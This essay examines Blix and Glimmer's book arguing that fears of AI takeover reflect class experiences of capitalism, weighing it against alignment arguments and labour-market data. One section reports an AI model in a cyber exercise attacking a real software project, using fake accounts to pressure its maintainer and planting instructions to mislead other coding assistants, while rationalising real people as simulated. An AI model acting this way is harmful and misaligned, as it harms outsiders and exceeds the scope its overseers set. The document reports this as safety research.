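# Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer on why people fear AI: the class-based critique of existential-risk talk and the alignment problem

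## The book and the fears it interprets

*Why We Fear AI: On the Interpretation of Nightmares* (2025) is a short book by the cognitive scientist Hagen Blix and the computer scientist Ingeborg Glimmer about stories in which artificial intelligence escapes human control and dominates or destroys humanity. Blix and Glimmer argue that these stories are largely about capitalism, and that owners, professionals and wage workers find them gripping for different reasons. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, mostly treat the same stories as forecasts about a technology and judge them on technical grounds. Blix and Glimmer instead ask what in people's lives makes such forecasts believable.

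Blix holds a PhD from New York University, where he worked on syntax and morphology, the structure of sentences and words. He has since written about AI for magazines and academic journals, including a paper on machine ethics. Glimmer works in Germany as a machine-learning researcher in industry. In Convergence's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, a podcast interview from the summer of 2025, Blix recalled that his interest began as technical curiosity, when linguists noticed how well a new type of neural network, the transformer, handled language. His political interest came later, when he and Glimmer began to wonder what it meant that companies had fed the public internet into private machines whose builders could not explain how they worked.

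Blix and Glimmer write from the left and for people who organize. A month before the book came out, they published *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley's Overlords* (2025) in *Jacobin*, about the power of the industry's employees to halt it. In *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* (2025), a review for the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, Nicolas Villarreal counts Mark Fisher, David Harvey and Silvia Federici among their influences. Blix refers readers to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), a study of how managers take knowledge of the work away from the people who do it.

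### The nightmares

Some of the worries in the introduction are concrete. Hollywood writers and actors struck in 2023 and won contracts that restrict the use of AI, and American dockworkers struck in 2024 for limits on automation. Blix and Glimmer also found another kind of fear in places not known for fanciful ideas.

In 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Academics, billionaires, former presidents and astronauts signed too, and at least two of the signatories have since won a Nobel Prize. Blix and Glimmer stress this to show that they have not picked out cranks. The same year, *Time* magazine ran an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, predicted that the most likely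 result of AI development is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." An animated circuit diagram accompanied the essay, growing like a tree until its crown took the shape of a mushroom cloud. Also in 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a venture capital conference that the best case was almost too good to imagine and the bad case was "lights out for all of us."

The fear has not faded since. The magazine Arc reports that Yudkowsky now puts the odds of doom at 99.5 percent, and his co-author Nate Soares puts them above 95 percent. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), Soares compared AI labs to engineers who invite passengers onto an airplane without landing gear, promise to build the gear in flight, and give themselves an 80 percent chance of success.

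The argument behind these warnings uses some specialized terms. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, uses the term more loosely. In a remark that Blix and Glimmer quote, he defines it as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed," a definition that would include a large conventional war. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. It goes further than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work."

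The alignment problem is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It arises from the way engineers build these systems. In the Convergence interview, Blix describes the basic procedure for a language model as hiding some words in a text, having the model predict them, and repeating this trillions of times. Engineers understand this procedure because they wrote it, but they know only in very general terms what the model has learned by the end. Developers don't write a list of aims into such a system, so they have to train it toward the behavior they want and then try to find out whether they got it.

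Together, these ideas make the case for fearing extinction. Somebody builds a superintelligence, it turns out not to be aligned, and people lose the conflict that follows. Connor Leahy, an AI developer who campaigns on these risks, described the last step in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), saying that if a more intelligent species wanted our resources, he would expect it to win. One can accept that a superintelligence would defeat us in a conflict and still doubt that anyone will build one soon, or that it would want anything that brought it into conflict with us.

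Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, often comes up when people ask how much weight such a risk deserves. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. If there might be very many of those generations, even a small reduction in the risk looks enormously valuable. People can worry about extinction without being longtermists, though, since the death of everyone now living is reason enough to want to avoid it. The book's introduction and first chapter don't use the terms "longtermism" or "alignment problem", but they do include something close to longtermist reasoning in the story of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He stole billions from depositors and reportedly wanted unlimited money to deal with the biggest existential risks. At least $500 million of the stolen money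 went into the AI company Anthropic.

### Capital, class and deskilling

Blix and Glimmer interpret these stories using terms from economics, mostly from the Marxist tradition. They use "capital" to mean assets that yield more assets, such as money, machines, patents or software that an owner uses to make a profit. Whether something is capital depends on how it is used, so a data center whose owner sells computing time is capital, while a computer on which its owner writes letters is just a possession. Blix and Glimmer add that capital has to keep growing, because an asset that no longer brings in profit stops being capital, even if it hasn't physically changed.

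A class is a group defined by its place in the economy, above all by whether its members live from owning assets or from wages. Income alone does not determine class, since a highly paid AI researcher still works for somebody else. Blix and Glimmer imagine one who wonders whether they would lose their job for speaking openly about the technology's risks. Blix and Glimmer are interested in how class changes a person's relation to technology. The owner of a forklift or a computer cluster sets the terms on which other people work with it.

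Blix uses "deskilling" in an unusual sense. In the Convergence interview he defines it as a change in the job, rather than in the worker's skills, after which an employer no longer has to pay whoever holds the job as a skilled worker. His example is a machinist who knew how to cut complicated metal parts to a high precision. With a computer-controlled machine tool, someone loads a digital model, the machine calculates the path of the cutting heads, and a worker with much less training can produce the part. The old machinist may know as much as ever, but he has lost the bargaining power that his knowledge used to give him.

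Blix distinguishes this from a rise in productivity. Suppose a part takes an hour to make and the worker earns $30 an hour. A machine that halves the time cuts the labor cost of the part to $15. So does a machine that leaves the time unchanged but lets the firm hire someone at $15 an hour. The firm saves the same amount either way, but the first machine lets people get more done, while the second makes somebody poorer. Blix thinks a good deal of technological development under capitalism mixes the two, and that AI now extends the process to people who work with text, images and other kinds of knowledge.

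### Reading a nightmare

Blix and Glimmer partly accept the cynical explanation of the extinction warnings, that fear is good advertising. But it does not explain why newspapers and television channels run such stories, or why the stories persuade people who are not selling AI. To explain this, they draw on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who once suggested in an interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism," and more specifically as anxiety about how capitalism uses technology "against us."

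Blix and Glimmer infer that if Chiang is right, Schmidt and a dockworker cannot be having the same nightmare, even if they describe it in the same words, because Schmidt is far more likely to be among the people using the technology than among the people it is used against. They therefore ask what makes each story resonate, and with which groups of people. The book's subtitle recalls Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams*, and its approach resembles his in allowing that a nightmare may be about something other than its apparent subject, and that two people may need different interpretations of the same nightmare.

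The publisher's description says Blix and Glimmer's book boldly asserts that fears about AI "are actually about capitalism," but the first chapter is more guarded. There they call their starting point a suspicion, and say that speculation about superintelligence is "often" speculation about AI as capital. They think a story of machines taking over can bring out something real about life under capitalism, or can hide the mechanism by putting a villain in its place. In these opening pages they draw on open letters, headlines, fables and the behavior of companies, and do not survey anyone about what frightens them.

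Blix and Glimmer do this in five chapters and 183 pages. The eight-page opening chapter, "Capital, Will, and Artificial Intelligence," introduces the idea that the pursuit of profit can look like the machines' own will, and applies it to the well-known fable of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips.

Chapter two, "Resistance Is Futile: There Is No Alternative," is the longest. It compares the history of computing with that of neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets should govern as much of social life as possible. Working Library's *Promises and perils*, a reading note on the book, quotes a passage near the chapter's end that lists what the authors think the two share: tools that people cannot understand, labor that disappears from view, "enclosures" that turn shared goods into private ones, bureaucracy, and the feeling that nothing else is possible. Blix told Convergence about a more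 literal connection. The original paper on the perceptron, an early neural network, cites Friedrich Hayek, one of neoliberalism's leading economists.

The second half of the book covers what institutions do with AI now. Chapter three, "Who Knows the Future: AI, Oppression, and Control," is about AI as an instrument of power. Blix and Glimmer repeat one of the book's arguments on this subject in their later essay *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*. They argue that a surveillance system that makes many mistakes can serve political repression very well, because people who cannot predict what will get them into trouble become careful about everything they say.

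Chapter four, "On Summoning Demon Gods," is about the economy. Its title echoes a name that the authors say the Luddites, the English machine-breakers, gave to the steam engine. In a passage quoted by A Working Library, Blix and Glimmer argue that when companies speak of productivity, they usually also want to automate supervision and lower wages. In another, they argue that the added value of the "10x engineer," the legendary programmer worth ten ordinary ones, comes from the wages of nine colleagues whom the company no longer pays. Chapter five, "Which Side Are You On," is about professionals, who have some of the privileges of those above them and increasingly face the same pressure as those below. According to Villarreal, the authors' main answer to the question in their title concerns this group and its belief that it earned its position through intelligence.

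### Three questions about a fear

One can ask of any fear whether it is true, where it comes from, and whom it serves. In 2024, dockworkers feared that automation would take their jobs. Whether it will depends on what the machines can do and what the port operators decide to buy. The fear comes from history, including what the shipping container did to an earlier generation of dockers. It helps the union if it brings members out on strike, and helps the employers if it persuades them to settle for less. Someone could understand the dockers' memories and the union's interests and still not know whether the cranes will replace them.

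Whether the fear of extinction is true depends on whether anyone can build a superintelligence and whether its makers could align it. Why the fear resonates is a question about its origin, and Blix and Glimmer write mostly about where such fears come from or whom they serve. They recognize that these questions are separate from whether a claim is true. In their essay on hype, they recommend taking the industry's boasts seriously, as something that "can be telling even if it isn't true."

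Blix and Glimmer do not always separate the question of why people believe stories about AI from the question of whether the stories are true. In the passage that A Working Library reproduces, they say that no AI is about to hunt everybody down, and that people find these stories convincing because the stories reflect real experiences of technology and capitalism. This explains why people believe the stories, but it also includes a judgment that the stories are literally false, which needs different evidence. In support of that judgment, Blix and Glimmer state flatly in the essay on hype that present-day language models do not think, want or scheme at all.

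## The paperclip machine read as a picture of capital

The case that stories of AI takeover are really about something else begins in chapter one, where Blix and Glimmer argue that people credit machines with a will that belongs to capital. They do not number their steps, but the argument has four premises:

1. Firms must seek profit or lose their place to others that do, so the machines they own operate as if they had a will.
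2. People cannot help imagining that somebody is in charge of the economy, although nobody is.
3. People cannot help imagining a mind behind any text they read, even when a machine produced it.
4. Now that machines owned for profit produce text, people merge the two imagined agents and picture an AI that wants what capital wants.

Blix and Glimmer conclude that talk about superintelligence is often about AI as capital. In their reading, the pursuit of profit causes the harm that is blamed on a clever tool in the paperclip story.

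### A will that belongs to nobody

Nobody seems to have chosen to ruin the climate, yet coal mines and oil wells keep running. Blix and Glimmer compare this to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings brooms to life to carry water and cannot stop them when the house floods. Unlike the brooms, oil wells run only because people work them. Boards of directors, not those workers, decide how much to pump, but even the directors are not free to choose otherwise.

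In the Convergence interview, Blix imagined the chief executive of ExxonMobil reading about climate change and deciding to leave the oil in the ground. Investors would expect lower profits, so the share price would fall, and the shareholders would vote the chief executive out and appoint someone who would drill. New shareholders would press for the same thing. From outside it looks as if ExxonMobil wants the oil, although no particular person has to want it. Blix and Glimmer write that machines take on this will when they become capital. An oil well can extract oil, but it must do so once it has to earn a return. They add that an owner may feel this will as their own, while an employee feels it as pressure from outside.

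Villarreal thinks history has refuted Marx's idea that capitalists only carry out what capital demands. He argues that when capitalists face little competition from one another, they can decide together not to invest, and that in recent decades they have done so and let industry decay. He grants that Blix and Glimmer mostly use the idea more narrowly, to describe the pressure on firms to automate and intensify work, and he agrees that this pressure has strongly shaped AI.

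A firm that declines to invest may still be seeking profit, though. The governments in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, regularly agree to pump less than they could to keep the price up, an example neither side discusses. So Villarreal's objection is stronger against the claim that capital must always grow than against the claim that firms must seek profit. The objection still matters for AI, because Blix and Glimmer themselves count only a handful of companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence, and a group that small might be able to agree to slow down.

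State-owned companies, which produce much of the world's oil, raise a different difficulty because they keep drilling too, even though their managers answer to a government and often have no outside shareholders to vote them out. The premise probably describes a strong tendency rather than a law, but that is enough for firms to behave as if they had a will. The stock market is only one of the pressures behind this tendency.

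### Two imagined minds

Blix and Glimmer quote the cultural critic Mark Fisher's remark that the centerlessness of global capitalism "is radically unthinkable." People may know that nobody runs the whole system and still feel that somebody must. Blix gives the example of a privatized railway in the Convergence interview. After the government sells the railway and the service gets worse, the public blames the government for something it no longer runs. Blix finds this incoherent, but the blame may be fair, since the government chose to sell. He also offers his own experience as evidence, saying that he understands the structure and has the feeling anyway. Many readers will recognize that, but it is weak evidence for a claim about what people in general cannot think.

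The premise about text has better support. Blix and Glimmer take it from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. When a dinner guest asks whether you can pass the salt, you work out that they want it by thinking about what is in their mind. Readers do the same with a chatbot's sentences, even when they know no person wrote them. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this in the 1960s, when people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions.

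This makes the impression that a machine has a mind equally poor evidence for and against its having one. People correctly form the same impression of each other.

The argument is weakest where it merges the two imagined agents. Blix and Glimmer argue that people picture future autonomous machines by extrapolating from the only autonomous technology they have known, technology as capital. This does fill a gap in Chiang's remark about fears of capitalism, the book's starting point. In the interview passage that downes.ca's *Ted Chiang* reproduces, Chiang applied his remark to most fears of technology, so it cannot explain what is special about AI. Blix's answer, in the Convergence interview, is that AI speaks, unlike an oil well.

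But Blix and Glimmer offer no experiment or survey showing that people draw on their experience of capital when they imagine an AI's aims, and the dates fit their account poorly. The paperclip story goes back to 2003, long before computers could hold a decent conversation, and the machine in it doesn't talk. Goethe published his poem in the 1790s, before factories had reached most of Germany. Apparently a story about a servant that carries an order too far can grip people without industrial capitalism behind it. The merging of the two agents might help explain why such stories spread so widely in 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, but it cannot explain where they came from.

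### Paperclips with and without a factory

Blix and Glimmer summarize a version of the story in which an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips turns essentially the whole Earth into them, a result its makers did not foresee. They see this as the sorcerer's apprentice story in an industrial setting. They think that setting should have made it obvious that the problem is what people do with tools when they produce for profit, but the story instead attributes the boardroom's desire to the tool, as if by coincidence.

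The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the paperclip story in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He chose an arbitrary goal to show that a superintelligence need not care about anything people care about. His machine turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its goal. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the AI in charge of production at a factory, which comes closer to the fable Blix and Glimmer have in mind.

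In Yudkowsky's later version of the story, there is no factory and nobody asks for paperclips. Developers try to give an AI some other goal, fail to control what it ends up valuing, and get a machine that values a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. Reading the story as a picture of production for profit suits Bostrom's factory quite well, but it fits Yudkowsky's version poorly, because that version contains no product and is about a failure of training.

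Two claims lie behind all these versions. The first, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any final goal, so a machine would not come to value human life simply by becoming more intelligent. The second, instrumental convergence, is that gaining resources and avoiding shutdown are useful steps toward most goals. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips, cure a disease or prove theorems, it will usually do better with more computers, energy and money, and it can't pursue that goal if someone switches it off. A machine could therefore take these steps without loving power or fearing death.

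Critics can question both claims. The orthogonality thesis concerns only which systems are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Instrumental convergence applies to systems that pursue a goal over a long time and with few limits, so a machine that only has to fetch one cup of coffee would gain little from acquiring vast resources.

Neither claim is about profit. A laboratory in an economy without private owners could also build a machine with the wrong goal, and the same reasoning would apply. The paperclip machine is also an odd picture of capital. A company switches to another product when nobody will buy its paperclips, whereas Bostrom's machine keeps making them even after it has killed everyone. The company and the machine do both accumulate without a natural stopping point. Instrumental convergence can explain that likeness without any projection, because a company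 also needs resources and has to survive, whatever it sells.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, compared AI with capital eight years before Blix and Glimmer did. He began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is built to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness* (2022) reprints this opening. Chiang argued that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they have stopped at nothing themselves, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image."

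The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang within a month, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on Slate Star Codex. He agrees that companies and superintelligences would both pursue one thing relentlessly and ignore the rest of what people value, but denies that this resemblance counts against the danger. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argues, and nobody infers from this that they will never exist. He also thinks that anyone who hunts for resemblances will find them, and jokes that Einstein, a superstar who drew money away from the humanities, naturally imagined stars that suck in everything around them. Finally, he disputes Chiang's history, saying that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that the technology industry took an interest later.

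Commenters under the post made two fair points against Alexander. One noted that he had given no reason to think AI dangerous. Another thought he had missed that Chiang was criticizing capitalism, and that Chiang could therefore be right about companies whatever turns out to be true of AI.

Alexander is accusing Chiang of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. That vision is no reason to believe or doubt the structure, which chemists accept because of how benzene behaves. The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for a claim is that somebody believes it. If people would have feared AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is not evidence of danger, though their arguments might still be good.

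Blix and Glimmer mostly avoid the fallacy. They present their thesis as a suspicion about what such speculation is often about, which leaves room for speculation that really is about AI. A thesis of that kind explains why a story resonates with a group of people, and true stories can resonate too. They go further when they write that the paperclip story produces a "false identification" by making superintelligence the issue. Whether superintelligence is an issue depends on the claims about goals and means, which chapter one does not discuss. Villarreal, who is much closer to their politics than Alexander is, has the same complaint about the whole book. He says that safety researchers have written extensive arguments for why AI would get out of control, and that Blix and Glimmer do not take them seriously.

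### What the machines now do

Blix and Glimmer also find reason for calm in the technology itself. They describe machine learning as a set of statistical techniques for extracting patterns from data, useful for predicting the shapes of proteins or playing Go, but "hardly the stuff of nightmares." This is still an accurate description of the method, but we can't infer much from it about what the method can produce.

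In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its AI, Claude, had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The model did raise the proven minimum share of the relevant numbers that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then used Claude to find a proof of the whole conjecture, which he released on November 20. The proof is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Chiang had once argued that ideas of superintelligence were arbitrary, giving as an example a machine that proves theorems too abstract for people to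 understand.

The proof shows that statistical training can produce abilities that experts lack, so calling a system "statistical" is not much of a reassurance. But the proof is not evidence that a system would act against its makers' wishes. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more directly relevant to what such systems might do.

In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers left internet access on and the safeguards against cyberattacks off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project,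 created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas," as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. On long tasks, software summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated internet responses or asked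 it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK," it continued in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Most commonly, models cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which plenty of human programmers keep. Models also reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which is circular. The researchers found no clearly bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was real.

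They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 in none. These rates are hard to compare because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models also suspected a test of their alignment more often, so they might behave worse when they suspect nothing.

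Chapter one warns that people see a person where there is only text, and such projection could explain some of the language people use about all this. The researchers call the one-sided arguments "motivated reasoning," and they admit that the motivation is hard to analyze. But the fake accounts existed whether or not anyone imagined a mind behind them. Projection also can't explain the gap between 60 percent and zero, since the same researchers applied the same test to models that all write fluently. Blix and Glimmer could reply that Mythos 5 wanted nothing and that training had only made some outputs more likely than others, but that would not have made the maintainer any safer.

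The incident is still far from an extinction scenario. Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal its testers had set, and Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity exercises.

Capital may be part of the cause of the machine's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, though they call their evidence relatively indirect because they lack information about how the companies train their models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to reward completion, since it sells its models to customers who want finished work. If that reason shaped the training, profit influenced how the machine behaved, and Blix and Glimmer have a better case than the one they make in chapter one. Safety researchers could accept this case too, since the system would still have done something its makers did not intend, whoever ought to decide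 what they intend. But the drive for profit would then be a cause of what the AI does, not just something people mistake for an AI's will, and the worry about the tool in the paperclip story would be justified.

Profit may not explain everything. A public laboratory would also reward a model for finishing its tasks, because a model that leaves them unfinished is not much use. A company whose product attacks strangers also has a commercial reason to fix the problem, since it risks losing customers. In the Convergence interview, Blix asks which parts of the paperclip story come from AI's technical properties and which from its role as an asset. For Mythos 5, one could begin to answer this by training otherwise similar models with more and less reward for completing tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that researchers with detailed knowledge of the training investigate further, and most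 people with that knowledge work for the companies.

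## How fear of AI differs by class

Quanta Magazine's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that stories about AI wanting to survive and seize resources reveal more about us than about language models. Blix and Glimmer had already asked who "us" is, and who counts as part of the "humanity" that AI supposedly threatens. They offer several readings, some much better supported than others.

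### Workers with a machine for a manager

Amazon films the warehouse workers who put goods into storage, and software scores how well and how fast they work. Blix told Convergence that this is why stories of a machine takeover resonate with them. A manager, pleasant or not, used to give the score that decided whether they kept their jobs, and now a program does.

Blix does not think the program is really in charge. It passes its numbers to a human manager, and the arrangement serves the interests of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder. But Blix argues that people feel the last link in a chain of command most intensely, just as an employee is frightened of the immediate boss despite knowing that the boss has a boss.

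This reading is the most solid, since the software already exists and workers can lose their jobs over its scores. But it explains a fear of being controlled by software better than a fear of extinction. A union could end much of the workers' fear by winning a human review of every dismissal. There is also no alignment problem here in the technical sense, since workers have reason to fear the software because it does what Amazon intends.

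A Working Library describes the same kind of supervision spreading to better-paid people, such as software engineers whose employers count the code changes they submit, or doctors whose employers look at changes in their patients' blood pressure.

### Recursive deskilling

The scoring software also takes over part of a manager's job. Blix finds it ironic that managers, whose job was to deskill workers, are now being deskilled by a machine. He calls the process recursive because each round of deskilling creates some better-paid jobs that become targets in a later round.

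The argument starts from the example of a machinist making a part. A machine that doubles the machinist's speed cuts the firm's labor cost per part by the same amount as one that lets the firm halve the wage.

However, somebody has to design and program the new machine, and can charge more for that work. Blix points out that no firm would pay that person $20 more to save $15 elsewhere, so total wages have to fall. Suppose a workshop employs eleven machinists at $30 an hour. The owner trains one of them to program the new machines, for $60 an hour, and replaces the other ten with operators at $15. The wage bill drops from $330 an hour to $210, and where everyone used to earn the same, the programmer now earns $45 an hour more than the operators. Because the programmer is now the highest-paid worker in the shop, somebody has a reason to write software that does the programming.

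Blix thinks the middle class came about in roughly this way. Its members earn extra because their work helps deskill other people, often in poorer countries.

A machine that halves the time also frees the workshop for the other half hour, which the sums leave out. This gives an owner a reason to prefer it to a machine that only lowers wages. The sums also leave out prices, which may fall if competitors buy the same machines. Workers would then get back as customers some of what they lost in pay.

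Villarreal has a different objection. He thinks companies use AI to make existing workers faster and then employ fewer of them, as in software engineering, and not simply to bring the least skilled workers up to speed. That still hurts workers, he says, but not in the way Blix and Glimmer describe. He also thinks they miss what workers can gain. Using a chatbot and a programming language he hardly knew, he built himself a tool in a few days that turns web pages into e-books.

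Employment studies from 2026 fit Villarreal's version somewhat better. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. If AI worked like the computer-controlled machine tool, beginners would be in demand, because employers would be replacing experienced staff with less expensive beginners.

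AI may not explain the decline in youth hiring everywhere. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Cayden Mak, who interviewed Blix for Convergence, blamed deskilling for the loss of entry-level jobs in the tech industry, and Blix agreed. That seems hasty, because deskilling in Blix's sense lowers the price of a skill and need not shut out the people who are cheapest to hire.

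These findings are all about jobs, while Blix's claim is mainly about pay. A Working Library describes a copywriter who keeps the job but has to write more for less money because so many others can now do the work, a change that a study counting jobs would miss.

### Professionals and Skynet

Blix and Glimmer's main explanation for the fear of AI concerns people in the upper part of this pyramid. In a passage that Villarreal quotes, they compare a robot that stows goods with the software that watches people stow. Stowing is the harder task, they argue, because a stower has to know the rules and also carry them out, while the software only has to recognize whether someone followed them. Amazon automated the watching first because it was easier. (Two months after the book came out, Amazon introduced a stowing robot called Vulcan, so the gap may not last.)

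Blix and Glimmer write that "the surveillance AI, not the stowing robot, reminds us of Skynet," the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. They argue that watching others goes with power, and that our society treats intelligence as the justification for power. A machine that takes over the watching therefore threatens people who believe they earned their place by being clever. They conclude that such people find the thought of being treated like those at the bottom "as scary as the thought of death."

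Villarreal doubts that people fear surveillance software more than robots. He points to the comments under YouTube videos by Boston Dynamics, a company known for robots that run and jump, and suggests that people fear general abilities that anyone could use for any purpose. He thinks robots become more frightening as they become more dexterous. YouTube comments are a poor sample, but Blix and Glimmer's passage rests on what reminds them of a film. The machine that hunts the heroine in that film is a robot in human form.

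Blix is more sympathetic to professionals in the Convergence interview. He says that teachers and therapists take pride in their work and see AI as a threat to its quality as well as to their income. A therapist may worry that a chatbot will harm patients, which is a different concern from losing status. Blix compares AI products to fast fashion, which might offer 20 percent lower quality at an 80 percent lower price and so drive decent mid-range products out of the market.

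The book's best-known example of a frightened professional is Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's neural networks. Hinton claims that more intelligent things generally control less intelligent ones. According to a Goodreads reviewer writing in January 2026, Blix and Glimmer take him to be talking about individuals within society and unknowingly justifying his own class position. The reviewer says they allow that he may have meant species, but then ask whether people control potatoes or potatoes control people. The reviewer calls this treatment absurd and adds that Hinton regularly advocates socialism.

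If Hinton meant individuals, he would be wrong, since brilliant people take orders from less intelligent ones in most large companies. The claim about species is harder to dismiss. Potatoes have benefited greatly from farming, but people alone decide whether to keep planting them. Hinton's motives don't affect whether the claim is true, and judging it by them would be the genetic fallacy.

### Owners, the climate and revolt

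Company owners don't face the risk of being demoted to the warehouse floor. Blix suggested to Convergence that they may be thinking of climate change instead. He assumes most of them would prefer a habitable planet, all else being equal, but cannot imagine giving up their wealth and power. Disaster then seems inevitable to them, and a story about an unstoppable machine feels true.

Eric Schmidt said something close to the first half of this in October 2024, when he told a conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back. But that is a reason to hope for superintelligence, and Blix's argument requires owners to fear it. Blix and Glimmer also reject the hope. In a line that Jim Loter quotes in another Goodreads review, they deny that people lack intelligence and blame capitalism for the failure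 to act on the climate.

The bookshop Firestorm's description of Blix and Glimmer's book presents the fear of an AI uprising as partly about workers' alienation, in which the tools workers made come back as an oppressive power. According to the description, the fear is "equally about fears of revolt and revolution for the ruling class," with the rogue AI standing for workers who free themselves.

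Blix and Glimmer seem to give this idea much less weight. Villarreal calls it "a brief aside." It does not appear in the introduction or chapter one, where the closest remark is that an owner may experience capital's will as their own. The publisher's own page for the book also omits the sentence about revolt. A reader who knows the book from a bookshop's website could easily mistake a side remark for half of the argument.

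This reading is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, because the imaginary AI stands for capital in chapter one and for labor here. Perhaps a nightmare can represent both, but if the AI can stand for whatever each group is supposed to fear, the interpretation will always fit.

There is good evidence outside the book that stories about robots began as stories about workers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), written three years after the Russian Revolution, introduced the word "robot," from the Czech *robota*, the forced labor that peasants owed their lords. In the play, a company sells artificial workers, who organize, issue a manifesto to the robots of the world and kill every human except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

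People worried about superintelligence still use the image of the rebellious servant. *AI Risks* (Schneier on Security, 2023) lists H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths, "artificial servants that rebelled against their creators," among their images. Malik (2024), in *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, finds a related fear in H. G. Wells, who imagined an atomic war that only a world government could end. Wells had that government imposed from above because he thought the common man "a violent fool in social and public affairs." Malik compares the awe and fear in Wells's story with the present mood about AI in Silicon Valley and at Davos.

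Writers have linked dangerous machines with unruly masses for a century, but that doesn't show what a particular chief executive fears today. Executives who fear unrest can also say so directly, without expressing it as a fear of machines. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that one in five people in the UK think AI will create civil unrest.

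### Disobedient employees and disobedient machines

Technical work also likens controlling AI to managing workers. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argue that neither an employment contract nor a reward, the score an AI system learns to maximize, can cover every situation. In their example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes knocks over a vase in its path because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human employee would walk around the vase without being told, since law and social norms fill the gaps in an employment contract. On this view, the alignment problem is partly the problem of giving machines something that fills the gaps in their rewards.

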